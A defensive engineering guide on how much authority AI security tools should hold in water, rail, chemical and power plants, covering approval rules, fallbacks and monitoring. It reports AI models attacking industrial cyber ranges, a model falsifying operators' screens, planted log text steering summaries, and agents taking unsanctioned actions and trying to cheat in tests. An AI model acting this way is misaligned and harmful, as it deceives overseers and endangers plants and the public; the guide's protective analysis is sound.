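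The design of the control loop also affects how much harm an attack can do. In simulations of power-grid frequency, Urbina and colleagues compared two controllers while an attacker manipulated the actuators. A controller that responded only to the current error left a lasting deviation. One that also accumulated past errors brought the frequency back to 60 hertz, but the temporary deviation could still be large enough to damage equipment. False sensor readings had the same lasting effect with either controller, so changing the controller would not remove the need for an independent measurement.

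## Deciding which actions the tool may take

A tool that has passed every test will still sometimes be wrong, so the company has to decide how much the tool may do without a person's approval, and it should decide this separately for each action. The same product could close a contractor's remote session by itself, need approval to isolate a PLC, and have no means of stopping a pump.

### Four authority levels

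| Authority level | What the tool does | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads a copy of the data and raises alerts | The tool cannot send messages to the plant, and it kept to the alarm budget in shadow operation |
| Advise | Recommends a response, which a person carries out | Staff can check the advice against other data, and text planted by an attacker rarely changes it |
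| Act after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out when a person agrees | Every action and its reversal work on the test bench, and approvers refuse wrong proposals in drills |
| Act alone within set limits | Carries out listed actions without asking | Enough of the triggers are real attacks, testers cannot provoke a harmful action, and the limits hold even if the model fails |

Each row adds to the evidence in the rows above it. A year of good alerts is a reason to trust the tool's alerts, but it shows very little about what happens to chlorine dosing when the tool isolates a PLC.

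For tools that only advise, CISA suggests passing their recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. This process works for proposals that can wait a week, such as tightening a firewall rule, but it is too slow during an attack.

### Responses ranked by physical consequence

The table ranks six common responses by what a mistake could do at the water works.

| Response | If the tool is wrong | Highest authority that usually makes sense |
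|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | An analyst loses about 20 minutes | Act alone |
| Close a remote session | A contractor has to log in again, perhaps halfway through a repair | Act alone, except during booked maintenance |
| Isolate the office link | Reports and work orders stop, but the pumps keep running | Act alone, once the company has run the plant with the link cut |
| Isolate a controller | The pump runs on, and nobody can see or command it remotely | Act after approval |
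| Block a control command | An operator's urgent command may fail | Act alone for commands that can wait, such as a new PLC program; otherwise advise |
| Trip equipment | Customers may lose water, and pressure may surge through the pipes | Advise |

Isolating a controller ranks as less dangerous than blocking a single command, even though isolation cuts off every command to the controller. Operators soon notice a missing controller and can send a technician, but they may assume that a blocked stop command has worked. At a remote site with no technician nearby, isolation is probably worse.

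Each plant also needs to check what depends on its office link. If the pumps follow a demand forecast from an office server, cutting the link leaves them following yesterday's forecast. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while maintaining critical services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The simplest test is to disconnect the link on a quiet day, with staff standing by, and see what stops.

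Tripping should stay with the safety instrumented system and simple devices such as the float switch, which respond to the water itself.

### How fast AI-assisted attacks move

The main argument for letting a tool act alone is that an attack may finish before anyone responds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this risk by having advanced AI models attempt whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes one of these ranges, Cooling Tower, as involving a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

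In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck on the IT parts, so the result showed little about its skill with control systems. By May, a newer version had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded that trend.

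Cooling Tower had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. The figures are success rates, so they also do not show how long an attack takes.

Attack times are available for AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company's office network with automated protection on its computers and no planted route for the attacker. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to take control of the network, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's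 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

These results come from tests that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The range also contained no plant.

*Zero Energy* supports automatic response mainly at sites where nobody reads the alerts at night. A security team on duty has plenty of time to respond to an attack that takes about fifteen hours. But an attack that starts at six in the evening would finish at about 9:20 the next morning, and the fastest run would fit within a night shift.

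Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models as attackers in a laboratory with real controllers, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm. One model was operating in the control zone little more than 16 minutes after it broke through the perimeter, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols. The firm has a commercial interest in such results and describes them as preliminary. It used two models but did not name them, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

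An attacker who reaches the control zone has not necessarily damaged anything. Suppose the tool detects the perimeter breach immediately, the attacker sends the first harmful command 16 minutes later, and the tank from the earlier examples takes another 30 minutes to overflow. The analyst then has 46 minutes before the overflow. If checking the alarm takes 20 minutes, the analyst would be too late to keep the attacker out of the control zone but could still save the electrical room. If the process became dangerous within a minute of the harmful command, the analyst would have at most 17 minutes and would be too late to do either.

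The attacker may also need several attempts. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language-model attackers on real PLCs, notes that even after a PLC accepts a command, the command may not affect the process, or the control logic may overwrite it.

Real attacks provide less evidence about speed. Attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states in the six months before October 2026, but nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI. The security firm Dragos found that an intruder had used commercial AI to identify a water-sector management interface in Mexico as a route towards the control systems. Help Net Security reports no evidence that the intruder reached them.

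The evidence supports automatic response at the edge of the plant network, where closing a session early could keep the attacker out and a mistake would do little harm. The case for isolating PLCs automatically is much weaker, because once an attacker has reached a PLC, the company needs to know what the process is doing before it disconnects anything.

The pressure to automate will probably grow. The NCSC expects open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.

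### Wrong and provoked responses

A tool that acts without human approval turns some of its false alarms into outages. An attacker may also trigger a false alarm on purpose so that the tool causes an outage.

Suppose a tool isolates any device that starts scanning the control network. An attacker who controls one engineering laptop sends scan messages that give the address of a pump's PLC as their source. The tool classifies the PLC as infected and cuts it off, so the operators lose control of the pump. The attacker doesn't need a password for the PLC or any knowledge of its program.

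This kind of impersonation is easy in many plants because Modbus and DNP3, two old protocols still common in industry, do not verify who sent a command (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025, *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*). In the Booz Allen laboratory, a model detected that a protective relay kept calling for a missing communications partner and worked out by itself how to impersonate that partner.

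Tricking the security tool into acting can be easier than attacking the plant directly. One of Booz Allen's controllers at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. An attacker facing such an obstacle could instead make the controller look infected so that the security tool removes it from the network.

The attacker can also choose when to trigger an isolation. One that is a nuisance in April could be serious during a heatwave, when the tank empties fastest. If the attacker triggers the response repeatedly, staff may even switch it off, leaving the system without that defence against a different attack.

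To reduce this risk, the tool should identify a device by the physical switch port its messages arrive through, which is harder to fake than an address. It should also isolate the suspected source before the target. In the example, it would disconnect the laptop and leave the PLC connected.

The company should then have testers try to get the tool to take each permitted action against each important device on the test bench, starting from every position an attacker might hold. If they succeed even once against a PLC the plant needs, that action should require approval.

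AI can make such tests faster to repeat. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, used a tool called ALOHA to reproduce an attack of more than 100 steps on a simulated water treatment plant. PNNL (2026) reports that this took three hours instead of weeks. Anthropic, whose Claude model ran the attacks, describes the figure as the laboratory's own estimate.

### Experiments with autonomous defenders

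Researchers have built defensive software that chooses its own responses, mostly with reinforcement learning. In this method, the software tries actions many times in a simulation and learns to prefer those that earn the highest reward.

*Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) simulates a plant network with 25 workstations, 3 servers, 5 operator screens and 50 PLCs. The attacker starts with one computer at Level 2 and spreads for months before trying to disrupt the PLCs or destroy the equipment. The defender sees only imperfect alerts. It can investigate a computer or act against the intrusion, and each action is penalized according to how much it disturbs normal work.

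The researchers compared the learned defender with an automated playbook, a fixed set of responses to given alerts. The defender protected more of the network and took less disruptive actions. It also coped better when the researchers changed the attacker's behaviour.

The simulation differed greatly from a real plant. An earlier paper on the same simulator, *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Control Network Cyber Security Orchestration* (2021), represents a PLC only by whether an attack has disrupted it, so no tank could overflow and no operator needed to send an urgent command. If the stated hourly rates cover the whole network, there were about 1.4 false alerts a day, less than half of the specimen alarm budget. The attacker was modelled on two people working full time, so the defender learned from attacks much slower than the 16-minute run in Booz Allen's laboratory.

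*L2M-AID* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model that summarises the alerts for a team of learned agents, one of which may carry out reversible containment actions. It reports a 97.2% detection rate, with over 80% fewer false positives and four times faster responses than the methods it was compared with. The detection rate does not distinguish between samples and whole attacks.

The system was evaluated by replaying recorded data, mainly from the SWaT test plant. Recorded readings do not change in response to the agent's actions, so the test can show whether the agent recognised an attack but cannot support the claim that the system keeps the physical process more stable.

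The system's reward also shows why a company should not leave safety to training. It adds three scores:

*R* = 1.0 × security + 2.0 × process stability + 0.1 × cost

The agent's reward gives process stability twice the weight of security, but the agent can still learn to take actions that disturb the process. For example, if stopping an attack earns 5 points and the action disturbs the process by 2 points, the total is 5 − (2 × 2) = 1, which still favors the action. A penalty makes a harmful action less attractive, but only a limit outside the model rules it out.

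More realistic tests exist for office networks. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran learned defenders on a virtual network with automated attackers and simulated users. The defenders had to protect the computers while keeping them available. They did better overall than a defender with hand-written rules and came closer to human operators' performance. The network included no physical process, so the test did not cover physical harm from lost availability, such as a flooded room or a missed chlorine dose.

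A better model for a plant would be the power-generation range that the SANS Institute built for Locked Shields, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes close to 70 physical control devices and 16 teams of human defenders, whose mistakes can halt generation. A vendor that wants its product to isolate controllers without human approval should be able to show results from a similar test, including counts of wrongful isolations and missed attacks.

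A further concern is that general-purpose AI agents do not reliably stay within their authorised scope. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during cyber testing in 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in another AISI test tried to get around the rules.

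### When isolation is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide whether an alarm justifies a response. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm reflects a real attack, *C* the cost of isolating wrongly and *L* the loss that isolating rightly avoids. Isolation saves *L* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it pays when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

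*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that isolating a PLC wrongly costs $200,000 and isolating it rightly avoids a $2 million loss. The threshold probability is 200,000 / 2,200,000, or 9.1%. In the earlier waterworks example, 5.4% of the tool's flags were real. At that probability, isolation saves $108,000 and costs $189,200 on average, so the flag alone does not justify it.

Independent evidence could change the result. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears during attacks divided by how often it appears during false alarms. Raising the probability of an attack from 5.4% (odds of 0.057 to 1) to the 9.1% threshold (odds of 0.1 to 1) requires a likelihood ratio of at least 1.75. An unfamiliar device on the network would just meet this requirement if it appeared in 35% of attacks and 20% of false alarms.

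The second piece of evidence must be independent of the first. If two detectors read the same level sensor, a stuck sensor will set off both, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

A ratio of 1.75 seems too easy to reach, partly because the 5.4% figure counts 60 flags from a single attack. Isolating the PLC at the first flag avoids the whole loss, so acting on the other 59 saves nothing more. The company should therefore apply the rule to incidents rather than to individual flags. Grouping the flags in the earlier example gave 211 incidents, of which only 1, or 0.5%, was real. At that rate, the necessary ratio rises to 21.

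The next table applies the rule to four responses, starting from that 0.5%. The costs are invented. The first two responses stop half of the attacks, so they avoid half the loss on average.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Loss avoided if right | Act above | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a remote session | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% | None beyond the alarm |
| Isolate the office link | $20,000 | $1 million | 2% | 4.2 |
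| Isolate a controller | $200,000 | $2 million | 9.1% | 21 |
| Trip equipment | $1 million | $2 million | 33% | 105 |

A company could reasonably let the tool close sessions based on its alarms alone, but require a second, independent sign of an attack before it cuts the office link. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 21 would have to appear in, say, 42% of attacks and only 2% of false alarms. No company will have records of enough attacks to measure these rates, so someone has to estimate them using their own judgment. This is a good reason to let a person decide whether to isolate a controller.

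**The rule fails when an attacker controls the alarm.** The calculation assumes that isolating the PLC during a real attack avoids a loss. If the attacker provoked the alarm to get the PLC isolated, the attack is real and *p* is close to 1, so the rule recommends the isolation the attacker wants.

Suppose half of all attackers only want to provoke an isolation, and they wait for a day when it costs $2 million. The other half would cause $2 million of damage unless the tool acted. Isolating then saves $2 million in half of the attacks and costs $2 million in the other half, so the average gain is zero even when the company is certain it is under attack. The company therefore has to choose a response that attackers gain nothing by provoking, such as disconnecting the laptop that sent the messages.

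The rule must also never be used to justify disabling a safety function. It compares average costs, so a large enough *L* could make a small chance of killing someone look acceptable. The plant is also most likely to need its emergency shutdown during an attack, and the SIL calculation does not account for a tool that switches the shutdown off at that moment. Disabling a safety function, like disabling any other essential function, must therefore be excluded from the possible actions before anyone estimates *C* and *L*.

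### Limits outside the model

The company should enforce the tool's limits in equipment that the model cannot change. For example, an engineer can prepare two firewall rules, one that closes remote sessions and one that cuts the link to the office network, and give the tool an account that can only switch those two on, so that the model cannot write a new rule whatever it concludes.

A list of permitted actions does not limit how often the tool takes them. The fifty pumping stations in the earlier example produce 144 false alarms a day. If each alarm isolated a station for 30 minutes, stations would be isolated for a total of 72 hours a day, an average of three stations at any time. A faulty update could isolate all fifty at once. A company-wide rate limit on isolations would prevent both.

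Isolations should expire, like the blocks in the hazard analysis, but expiry can let an attacker back in. It is safer to keep a contractor's session closed by default until somebody reopens it, because the plant can usually do without it. A connection that the process needs should reconnect automatically before its absence does harm. If a tank holds four hours of supply and its isolated pump has stopped, the isolation has to end early enough for the pump to refill the tank, and staff have until then to find out what happened.

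An expiry time means little if the tool can repeat the action a second later, so each repeat should need a person's approval.

Staff also need a way to reverse an action without using the tool. If the tool disconnects a switch that can only be reconnected through that same switch, somebody has to drive to the site. A labelled manual bypass in the control room avoids this, if an attacker cannot operate it over the network. Reconnecting a PLC does not undo what the process did while it was disconnected, so the operator should check the water level and chlorine concentration before returning to automatic control.

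For the water works, the rules might read:

1. The tool may close remote sessions and cut the office link. It shall have no account or network path that allows any other action without approval.
2. The tool may cut the office link once in 24 hours, and only when two independent sources indicate an attack. Any further cut needs approval.
3. The office link shall reconnect after two hours unless the duty manager extends the cut.
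4. The tool may propose to isolate a PLC, one at a time across the whole company. If nobody approves within 10 minutes, the PLC shall stay connected and the proposal shall go to the next person on the rota.
5. No action shall block a stop command, silence a process alarm or affect the safety instrumented system.
6. The operator on shift shall be able to reverse every action from the control room with the tool switched off.

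The two-hour limit in the third rule is a judgement, so a works that has run for a week without its office link could choose a longer one.

### Approval by someone who can refuse

Human approval is a safeguard only if the approver has enough time and information to say no. In the earlier tank timeline, 12 minutes pass between the alarm and the operator's decision. If three proposals arrive together, each gets 4 minutes, which is probably too little to check a camera and phone the site.

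The approver also needs information that the attacker cannot alter. In Booz Allen's SCADA test, a model reached a gateway with live connections to 14 devices and took over the control-room display. The model identified that it could send commands to the controllers while falsifying the operators' screens. An approver who looks only at those screens may approve a harmful isolation or refuse a necessary one. A camera, a gauge on the tank or a phone call to someone beside the tank is a better check.

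A useful proposal for an action fits on one page. It identifies the device, lists the evidence with the source of each piece, and states what will stop working, how to reverse the action, and how long the plant can wait for a decision. If a language model writes the summary, the approver should be able to open the original readings, because an attacker could have planted text in a log that influenced the wording.

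The company has to decide in advance what the tool does if nobody answers a request for approval. It should leave a PLC connected, as in the fourth rule above, because it has less information about the process than the person it failed to reach. A site with nobody on call at night has no practical way to get approval then, so it should either pay for cover or rely on physical limits such as the float switch.

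Drills can show whether approvers catch the tool's mistakes. Over a few months, a supervisor could send an approver 20 practice proposals that the tool cannot carry out, 5 of them clearly wrong. If the approver accepts all 5, approval adds little but delay, and the tool is in effect acting alone. The company should then demand the evidence required for a tool that acts without approval, or reduce the tool's authority.

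## Designing and testing the fallback

As well as limits on a tool's actions, the company needs a fallback that takes over when the tool is wrong, unavailable or no longer trusted. CISA recommends a mechanism for returning any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. It also recommends that incident procedures explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system.

CISA advises companies to list their AI components and everything that relies on them. At the water works, the list might include the night rota's alerts, a firewall that takes instructions from the tool, and a weekly report that replaced a manual review of set points. Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) points out that people who don't know what depends on a device cannot predict what switching it off will break. In the Honeywell survey it describes, 42% of organisations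 with a good inventory recovered from their most significant incident within six hours, compared with 25% of the others. The second group had only 91 respondents, and well-organised companies may recover faster for other reasons.

### Losing alerts and losing the command path

If a tool that reads a copy of the traffic is out of service, the pumps keep running, but nobody sees the attacks that only the tool would have caught. Staff can partly compensate by reviewing set-point changes every day, reading the tank's own gauge more often and closing contractors' sessions.

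If commands pass through the tool, its failure can also stop operators from controlling the pump. Losing control needs a response within the process safety time, whereas losing only detection can often wait until morning.

| Problem | Tool that reads a copy of the traffic | Device that commands pass through |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | Staff check set points and gauges by hand | Commands go round it or stop, depending on its design |
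| It slows down | The analyst assumes that alerts will arrive late | Staff bypass it once the delay exceeds a fixed limit |
| It contradicts other evidence | Staff act on a gauge or camera until they find the cause | It loses its authority to block but keeps sending alerts |
| An attacker may control it | Staff cut its management link and change every password it held | Staff do the same and remove it from the path by hand |

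In the last case, staff should not use the tool's own screen to check whether it is healthy. The vendor may also know about a problem before the customer does. CISA recommends that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The contract should name the person at the plant the vendor must call.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a network device stops working, it fails open if traffic continues unchecked and fails closed if traffic stops. Electricians may expect the opposite, because an open circuit carries no current, so the contract should describe the behaviour in full.

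| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| What continues | All commands, including an attacker's | Only what the PLC and local panels do by themselves |
| Main harm | A harmful command reaches the pump | An operator's stop command does not reach the pump |
| How an attacker could use it | Crash the device, then send commands | Crash the device to cut off the operators |
| Where it usually fits | Between the control room and a PLC | At the office link and for remote sessions |

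Suppose the device fails twice a year, for four hours each time, and an attacker sends one harmful command a year at a random moment. If the device fails open, the chance that the command arrives during a failure is 8 hours out of 8,760, or about 0.1%. If it fails closed, the operators will lose remote control of the pump for eight hours a year. On these figures, failing open is better for this pump.

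The calculation no longer holds if the attacker can crash the device by flooding it with traffic, because the attacker will then send the harmful command while the device is down. The company should treat every unexplained crash as a possible attack and keep a simple firewall with fixed rules in the same path. A failed device cannot separate urgent commands from dangerous ones, so other equipment has to do any such sorting.

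Engineers usually make a device fail open by fitting a hardware bypass, a relay that sends traffic through the device as long as the relay receives power and a regular signal. If either stops, a spring moves the contacts and joins the two network cables directly. The connection may drop briefly while the equipment at each end re-establishes it, so engineers should measure the interruption on the test bench.

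A bypass does not remove a firewall rule that the tool set before it failed, so staff need the separate means of reversing actions described earlier. The bypass also will not trip if the tool keeps running but wrongly blocks commands, so it needs a manual switch that nobody can operate over the network. The device must discard any commands it was holding, because a start command that arrives ten minutes late could be dangerous.

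### A safe state for a train, a reactor and a power grid

Whether a device should fail open or closed depends on the plant's safe state, and that differs between sectors.

A train can usually stop. At 100 kilometres an hour and a braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs about 40 seconds and 550 metres. If the tool between the control centre and the interlocking fails closed, no new route requests get through, so trains wait at red signals. Commands that protect people still work because they have their own path.

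The trains cannot wait indefinitely, especially in a tunnel on a hot day. Suppose six trains are stuck between stations, two of them in a tunnel, and the railway has decided that nobody should wait in the tunnel for more than 20 minutes. A signaller at the interlocking's local panel needs 5 minutes to move each train. Starting with the tunnel clears it in 10 minutes, and the last train moves off within half an hour. But if the signaller needs 15 minutes to reach the panel, the second train leaves the tunnel after 25 minutes and the fallback fails. The railway would then have to staff the panel or let the device fail open. Failing open is fairly safe here because the interlocking still rejects conflicting routes.

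A chemical reactor can be dangerous while it shuts down. Suppose a reactor runs at 90°C and must stay below 130°C. If the whole charge reacted without cooling, it would heat the contents by 150°C. If cooling is lost while a fraction *u* of the charge is unreacted, the temperature could reach (90 + 150*u*)°C. With 60% unreacted, that is 180°C. Switching everything off is safe only once *u* falls below 40/150, or about 27%.

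If the unreacted share halves every 30 minutes after the feed stops, reaching 27% takes about 35 minutes. During that time the cooling and the stirrer have to keep running. A security device that fails closed could prevent the operator from increasing the cooling in the middle of this sequence, so it should fail open. The fallback would then be:

1. The bypass joins the cables, and the operator confirms from a local thermometer that the cooling responds.
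2. If there are signs of an attack as well as a fault, the operator stops the feed from a local switch.
3. Cooling and stirring continue for at least 35 minutes, and longer if the temperature has not settled.
4. The safety instrumented system stays active throughout, with no connection to the tool.

The analyst should expect false alarms during the shutdown, though an attacker might choose the same moment.

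**A power grid cannot simply stop.** Supply has to match demand at every moment, and a blackout is itself the harm the company wants to prevent. Suppose a 10,000-megawatt grid running at 50 hertz loses a 500-megawatt power station. If its rotating machines store four seconds' worth of full output, the frequency initially falls by:

50 × (500 / 10,000) / (2 × 4) = 0.31 hertz per second

Without any response, the grid's frequency would reach 49 hertz in about three seconds, too quickly for any analyst to act. Governors, which adjust each turbine according to the frequency measured on site, therefore have to respond without waiting for a command, and the protection relays have to work without the security tool.

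If a device between the control centre and the power stations fails, it can affect the electricity supply within minutes. Suppose it fails closed, blocking the control centre's commands, in the morning, when demand rises by 20 megawatts a minute and the governors have 300 megawatts in reserve. Without a fallback, the reserve lasts 15 minutes. A dispatcher can phone the stations instead. If each call takes 3 minutes and adds 50 megawatts, one dispatcher adds about 17 megawatts a minute. The reserve then shrinks by about 3 megawatts a minute and lasts about an hour and a half. Two dispatchers add about 33 megawatts a minute, which is enough to keep up with demand.

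Failing open avoids the phone calls but might let an attacker open breakers. The company could put a firewall with fixed rules behind the device. The firewall would accept generation set points within each station's limits and reject remote switching while the bypass is active. Staff would then have to switch breakers on site, so this works only if they can get there in time.

### Telling a quiet tool from a dead one

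A detector that sends no alerts may have found nothing, or it may have stopped working. If a tool averages three false alarms a day and they occur independently, about 5% of days, or 18 a year, will have none. In practice, false alarms cluster, so there will probably be even more days without one. A tool could easily be broken for a day or two before staff noticed.

A heartbeat is a short message that the tool sends at fixed intervals, perhaps every ten seconds, to a separate program called a watchdog. The watchdog alerts the analyst after three missed heartbeats. A basic heartbeat shows only that the software is running. If somebody unplugs the cable from the network tap, the tool may keep sending heartbeats while it receives no data. Each heartbeat should therefore include the time of the latest reading and the fingerprint of the model file in use.

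The company can learn more by testing the tool with a known input. Once an hour, the watchdog adds an obviously false reading to the tool's copy of the data, such as a tank level that jumps by two metres. The tool should raise an alarm within five minutes. If it doesn't, the watchdog repeats the test, and if the tool misses that one too, the watchdog treats it as failed. With hourly tests, staff would find a silent failure after about 40 minutes on average and 70 at worst. With daily tests, the average would be more than 12 hours.

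The hourly test input should be easy to detect, because its purpose is to find a tool that has stopped working. The specimen requirement allows a working tool to miss one attack in ten. If the hourly test were that hard, a working tool would miss two in a row about every four days. Harder attacks belong in the periodic retests.

An attacker who learns the test pattern could disguise a real attack as a test. The watchdog should therefore run tests at random times, withhold those times from the tool, and discard only the alarm that the test should trigger. Engineers must also keep test readings out of the training data.

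Even hourly tests are too slow for a tank that can overflow in 30 minutes, so the float switch remains necessary.

### When to stop using the learned model

CISA advises companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. It also describes monitoring an AI system's output with statistical process control, a standard method for spotting unusual values in a series. CISA's example is a maintenance model, but the method also works on alarm counts. If a tool averages three independent false alarms a day, a day with ten or more should occur about once in two and a half years.

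For the water works, the thresholds might be:

| Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Three missed in a row | Treat the tool as stopped |
| Test inputs | Two missed in a row | Treat the tool as stopped |
| Sensor data | A required sensor silent for 5 minutes | Ignore the model's scores for that process |
| False alarms | Ten in one day | Withdraw the tool's authority to act, but keep its alerts |
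| Delay to commands | More than 50 milliseconds, five times in a row | Switch to the hardware bypass |

Ten alarms in a day could also mean that an attack is under way, so an analyst has to check them before counting them as false. If the tool shut itself off after ten alarms, an attacker could provoke ten and then work unobserved.

Several protections should keep working without the model. They include the PLC's ordinary limit alarms, the float switch and a fixed list of the computers that may send commands to each PLC. Help Net Security reports that the SANS instructor Michael Hoffman recommends further checks between an AI system and a controller. The controller should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how quickly a value can change and flag anything outside the normal operating range. A person should approve safety-related changes.

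Hoffman proposed these checks for AI that runs the process, but a PLC can apply them to any set point, including one from an attacker with a stolen password. In the survey he wrote about, 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and another 26% of respondents did not know whether theirs could. A company that does not know cannot design a fallback until somebody traces the connections between its AI and its control systems.

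### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for software that is useful but hard to verify. It combines a complex controller that normally runs the equipment, a simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly, and a monitor that switches from one to the other.

The monitor does not judge whether the complex controller's decisions are good. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the equipment safe if it took over now. Suppose a learned controller fills the tank when electricity is cheap, and the simple controller only stops the pump. The water can rise by at most *r* millimetres a minute, the monitor checks the level every Δ minutes, and the pump takes *d* minutes to stop. The monitor has to switch while the remaining space is at least:

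*r* × (Δ + *d*)

If the water rises at most 10 millimetres a minute, the simple controller checks the level every minute and the pump takes 2 minutes to stop, the water can rise 30 millimetres before the pump stops. The simple controller therefore has to step in when the water is 30 millimetres below the top of the tank. Whatever the learned controller does below that level, the tank cannot overflow if the measurements are right and the simple controller works.

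A fallback is attractive for security tools because nobody would need to verify the neural network. This works reasonably well for a tool that blocks commands, because a firewall with fixed rules can take over. But no simple substitute can do a detector's job, even less efficiently. The limit alarms that remain without the detector miss most of the attacks it was meant to find.

The monitor also has no measurement of how close an intruder is to reaching a PLC, whereas it can use the water level to calculate how close the tank is to overflowing. And Simplex relies on true measurements, which an attacker may falsify.

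An attacker may want the system to switch to the fallback. A needless switch makes an ordinary Simplex system somewhat less efficient, but it removes the only protection against an intruder if nothing except the complex part can detect one. Simplex is therefore a useful model for protecting the process with something simple that uses its own sensor, but the company still needs people to look for the intruder while the tool is off.

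### How long people can run a plant by hand

Operators need to run the plant manually when they lose the control path or can no longer trust it, but not when they lose only a detector. Help Net Security reports, for example, that operators at US water systems lost monitoring or control in 2026 when attackers reached internet-facing PLCs.

On 17 November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group in Washington, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which argues that US AI security policy should make operational resilience a central objective. The report cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026).

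The figure almost certainly comes from the 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners mentioned at the start, which SANS presented a week before the coalition's report. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the same 15%. SANS asked practitioners whether their critical processes could keep running safely for that long without centralised SCADA or DCS control, and another 34% said they were partially capable. The answers are self-assessments, so the 15% does not measure how many have actually done it.

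Security leaders were far more optimistic. All of them expected their plants to survive a full compromise of the office IT, 62% by managing temporarily on manual controls and 38% by running indefinitely on control systems cut off from the office. Some of the gap may come from differences in the questions, since a plant that loses its office network can still have a working SCADA system. The leaders were also a smaller sample. But only 14% of them reported routine technical testing, so the practitioners' doubts deserve more weight.

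Other SANS Institute surveys report higher figures for less demanding criteria. In 2023, 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. In a survey of water facilities, 61% had tested and confirmed manual operation without SCADA or DCS, while 39% could not do it or were unsure. Neither figure is tied to a duration, so both are compatible with 15% lasting beyond two days.

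Staffing helps explain why 48 hours is difficult. Suppose the company with fifty pumping stations needs someone to visit each one every two hours, and a visit takes 30 minutes including travel. One technician can cover four stations, so each shift needs 13 technicians, or 39 a day across three shifts. A company with 20 technicians could run only about half its stations this way.

The need can also last much longer than 48 hours. Christopher (2025) reports in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* that only 37% of organisations finished remediating incidents within a day of containing them, while 19% needed more than a month and 3% more than a year. These figures cover attacks on control systems of all kinds, not failures of security tools, and many plants will have run partly automatically in the meantime. A company should still decide what it would do on the third day, such as supplying fewer districts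 or buying water from a neighbour.

Transport companies may depend on a supplier's system and have no manual substitute for it. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) gives the example of Collins Aerospace, where a crippled software system caused weeks of flight delays and cancellations in 2025.

### Returning the tool to service

Hoffman pointed out after the 2025 SANS survey that restoring operations safely can take a long time. Staff have little reason to rush the restoration of a detector, because the plant can run without it. CISA advises keeping a record of a known good state so that staff can tell when they need to restore a system from a backup.

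Before the tool returns, the company should require that:

- somebody has found the cause, or replaced every part that could have caused the failure
- the software and model file match the fingerprints of the approved versions
- the tool passes the locked reference dataset and the test inputs
- it has run for a week in shadow operation within the alarm budget
- a process engineer and a security analyst have both approved its return

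If an attacker may have controlled the tool, staff should reinstall it from a clean copy and issue new passwords. They should also keep data from the incident out of the next training record. After a simple power failure, passing the fingerprint and test-input checks may be enough, and a week of shadow operation would be excessive. In either case, the tool should only observe at first, and staff should restore its authority to act gradually, one action at a time.

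### A fallback drill

Discussion exercises are the most common test of incident response plans, used by 68% of respondents in Christopher's survey. They are a good way to find missing contacts in a phone list. A SANS Institute article recommends holding one every quarter, with engineers involved. But a discussion cannot test whether a relay trips or a local panel still works, so the company should also hold a live drill, perhaps once a year.

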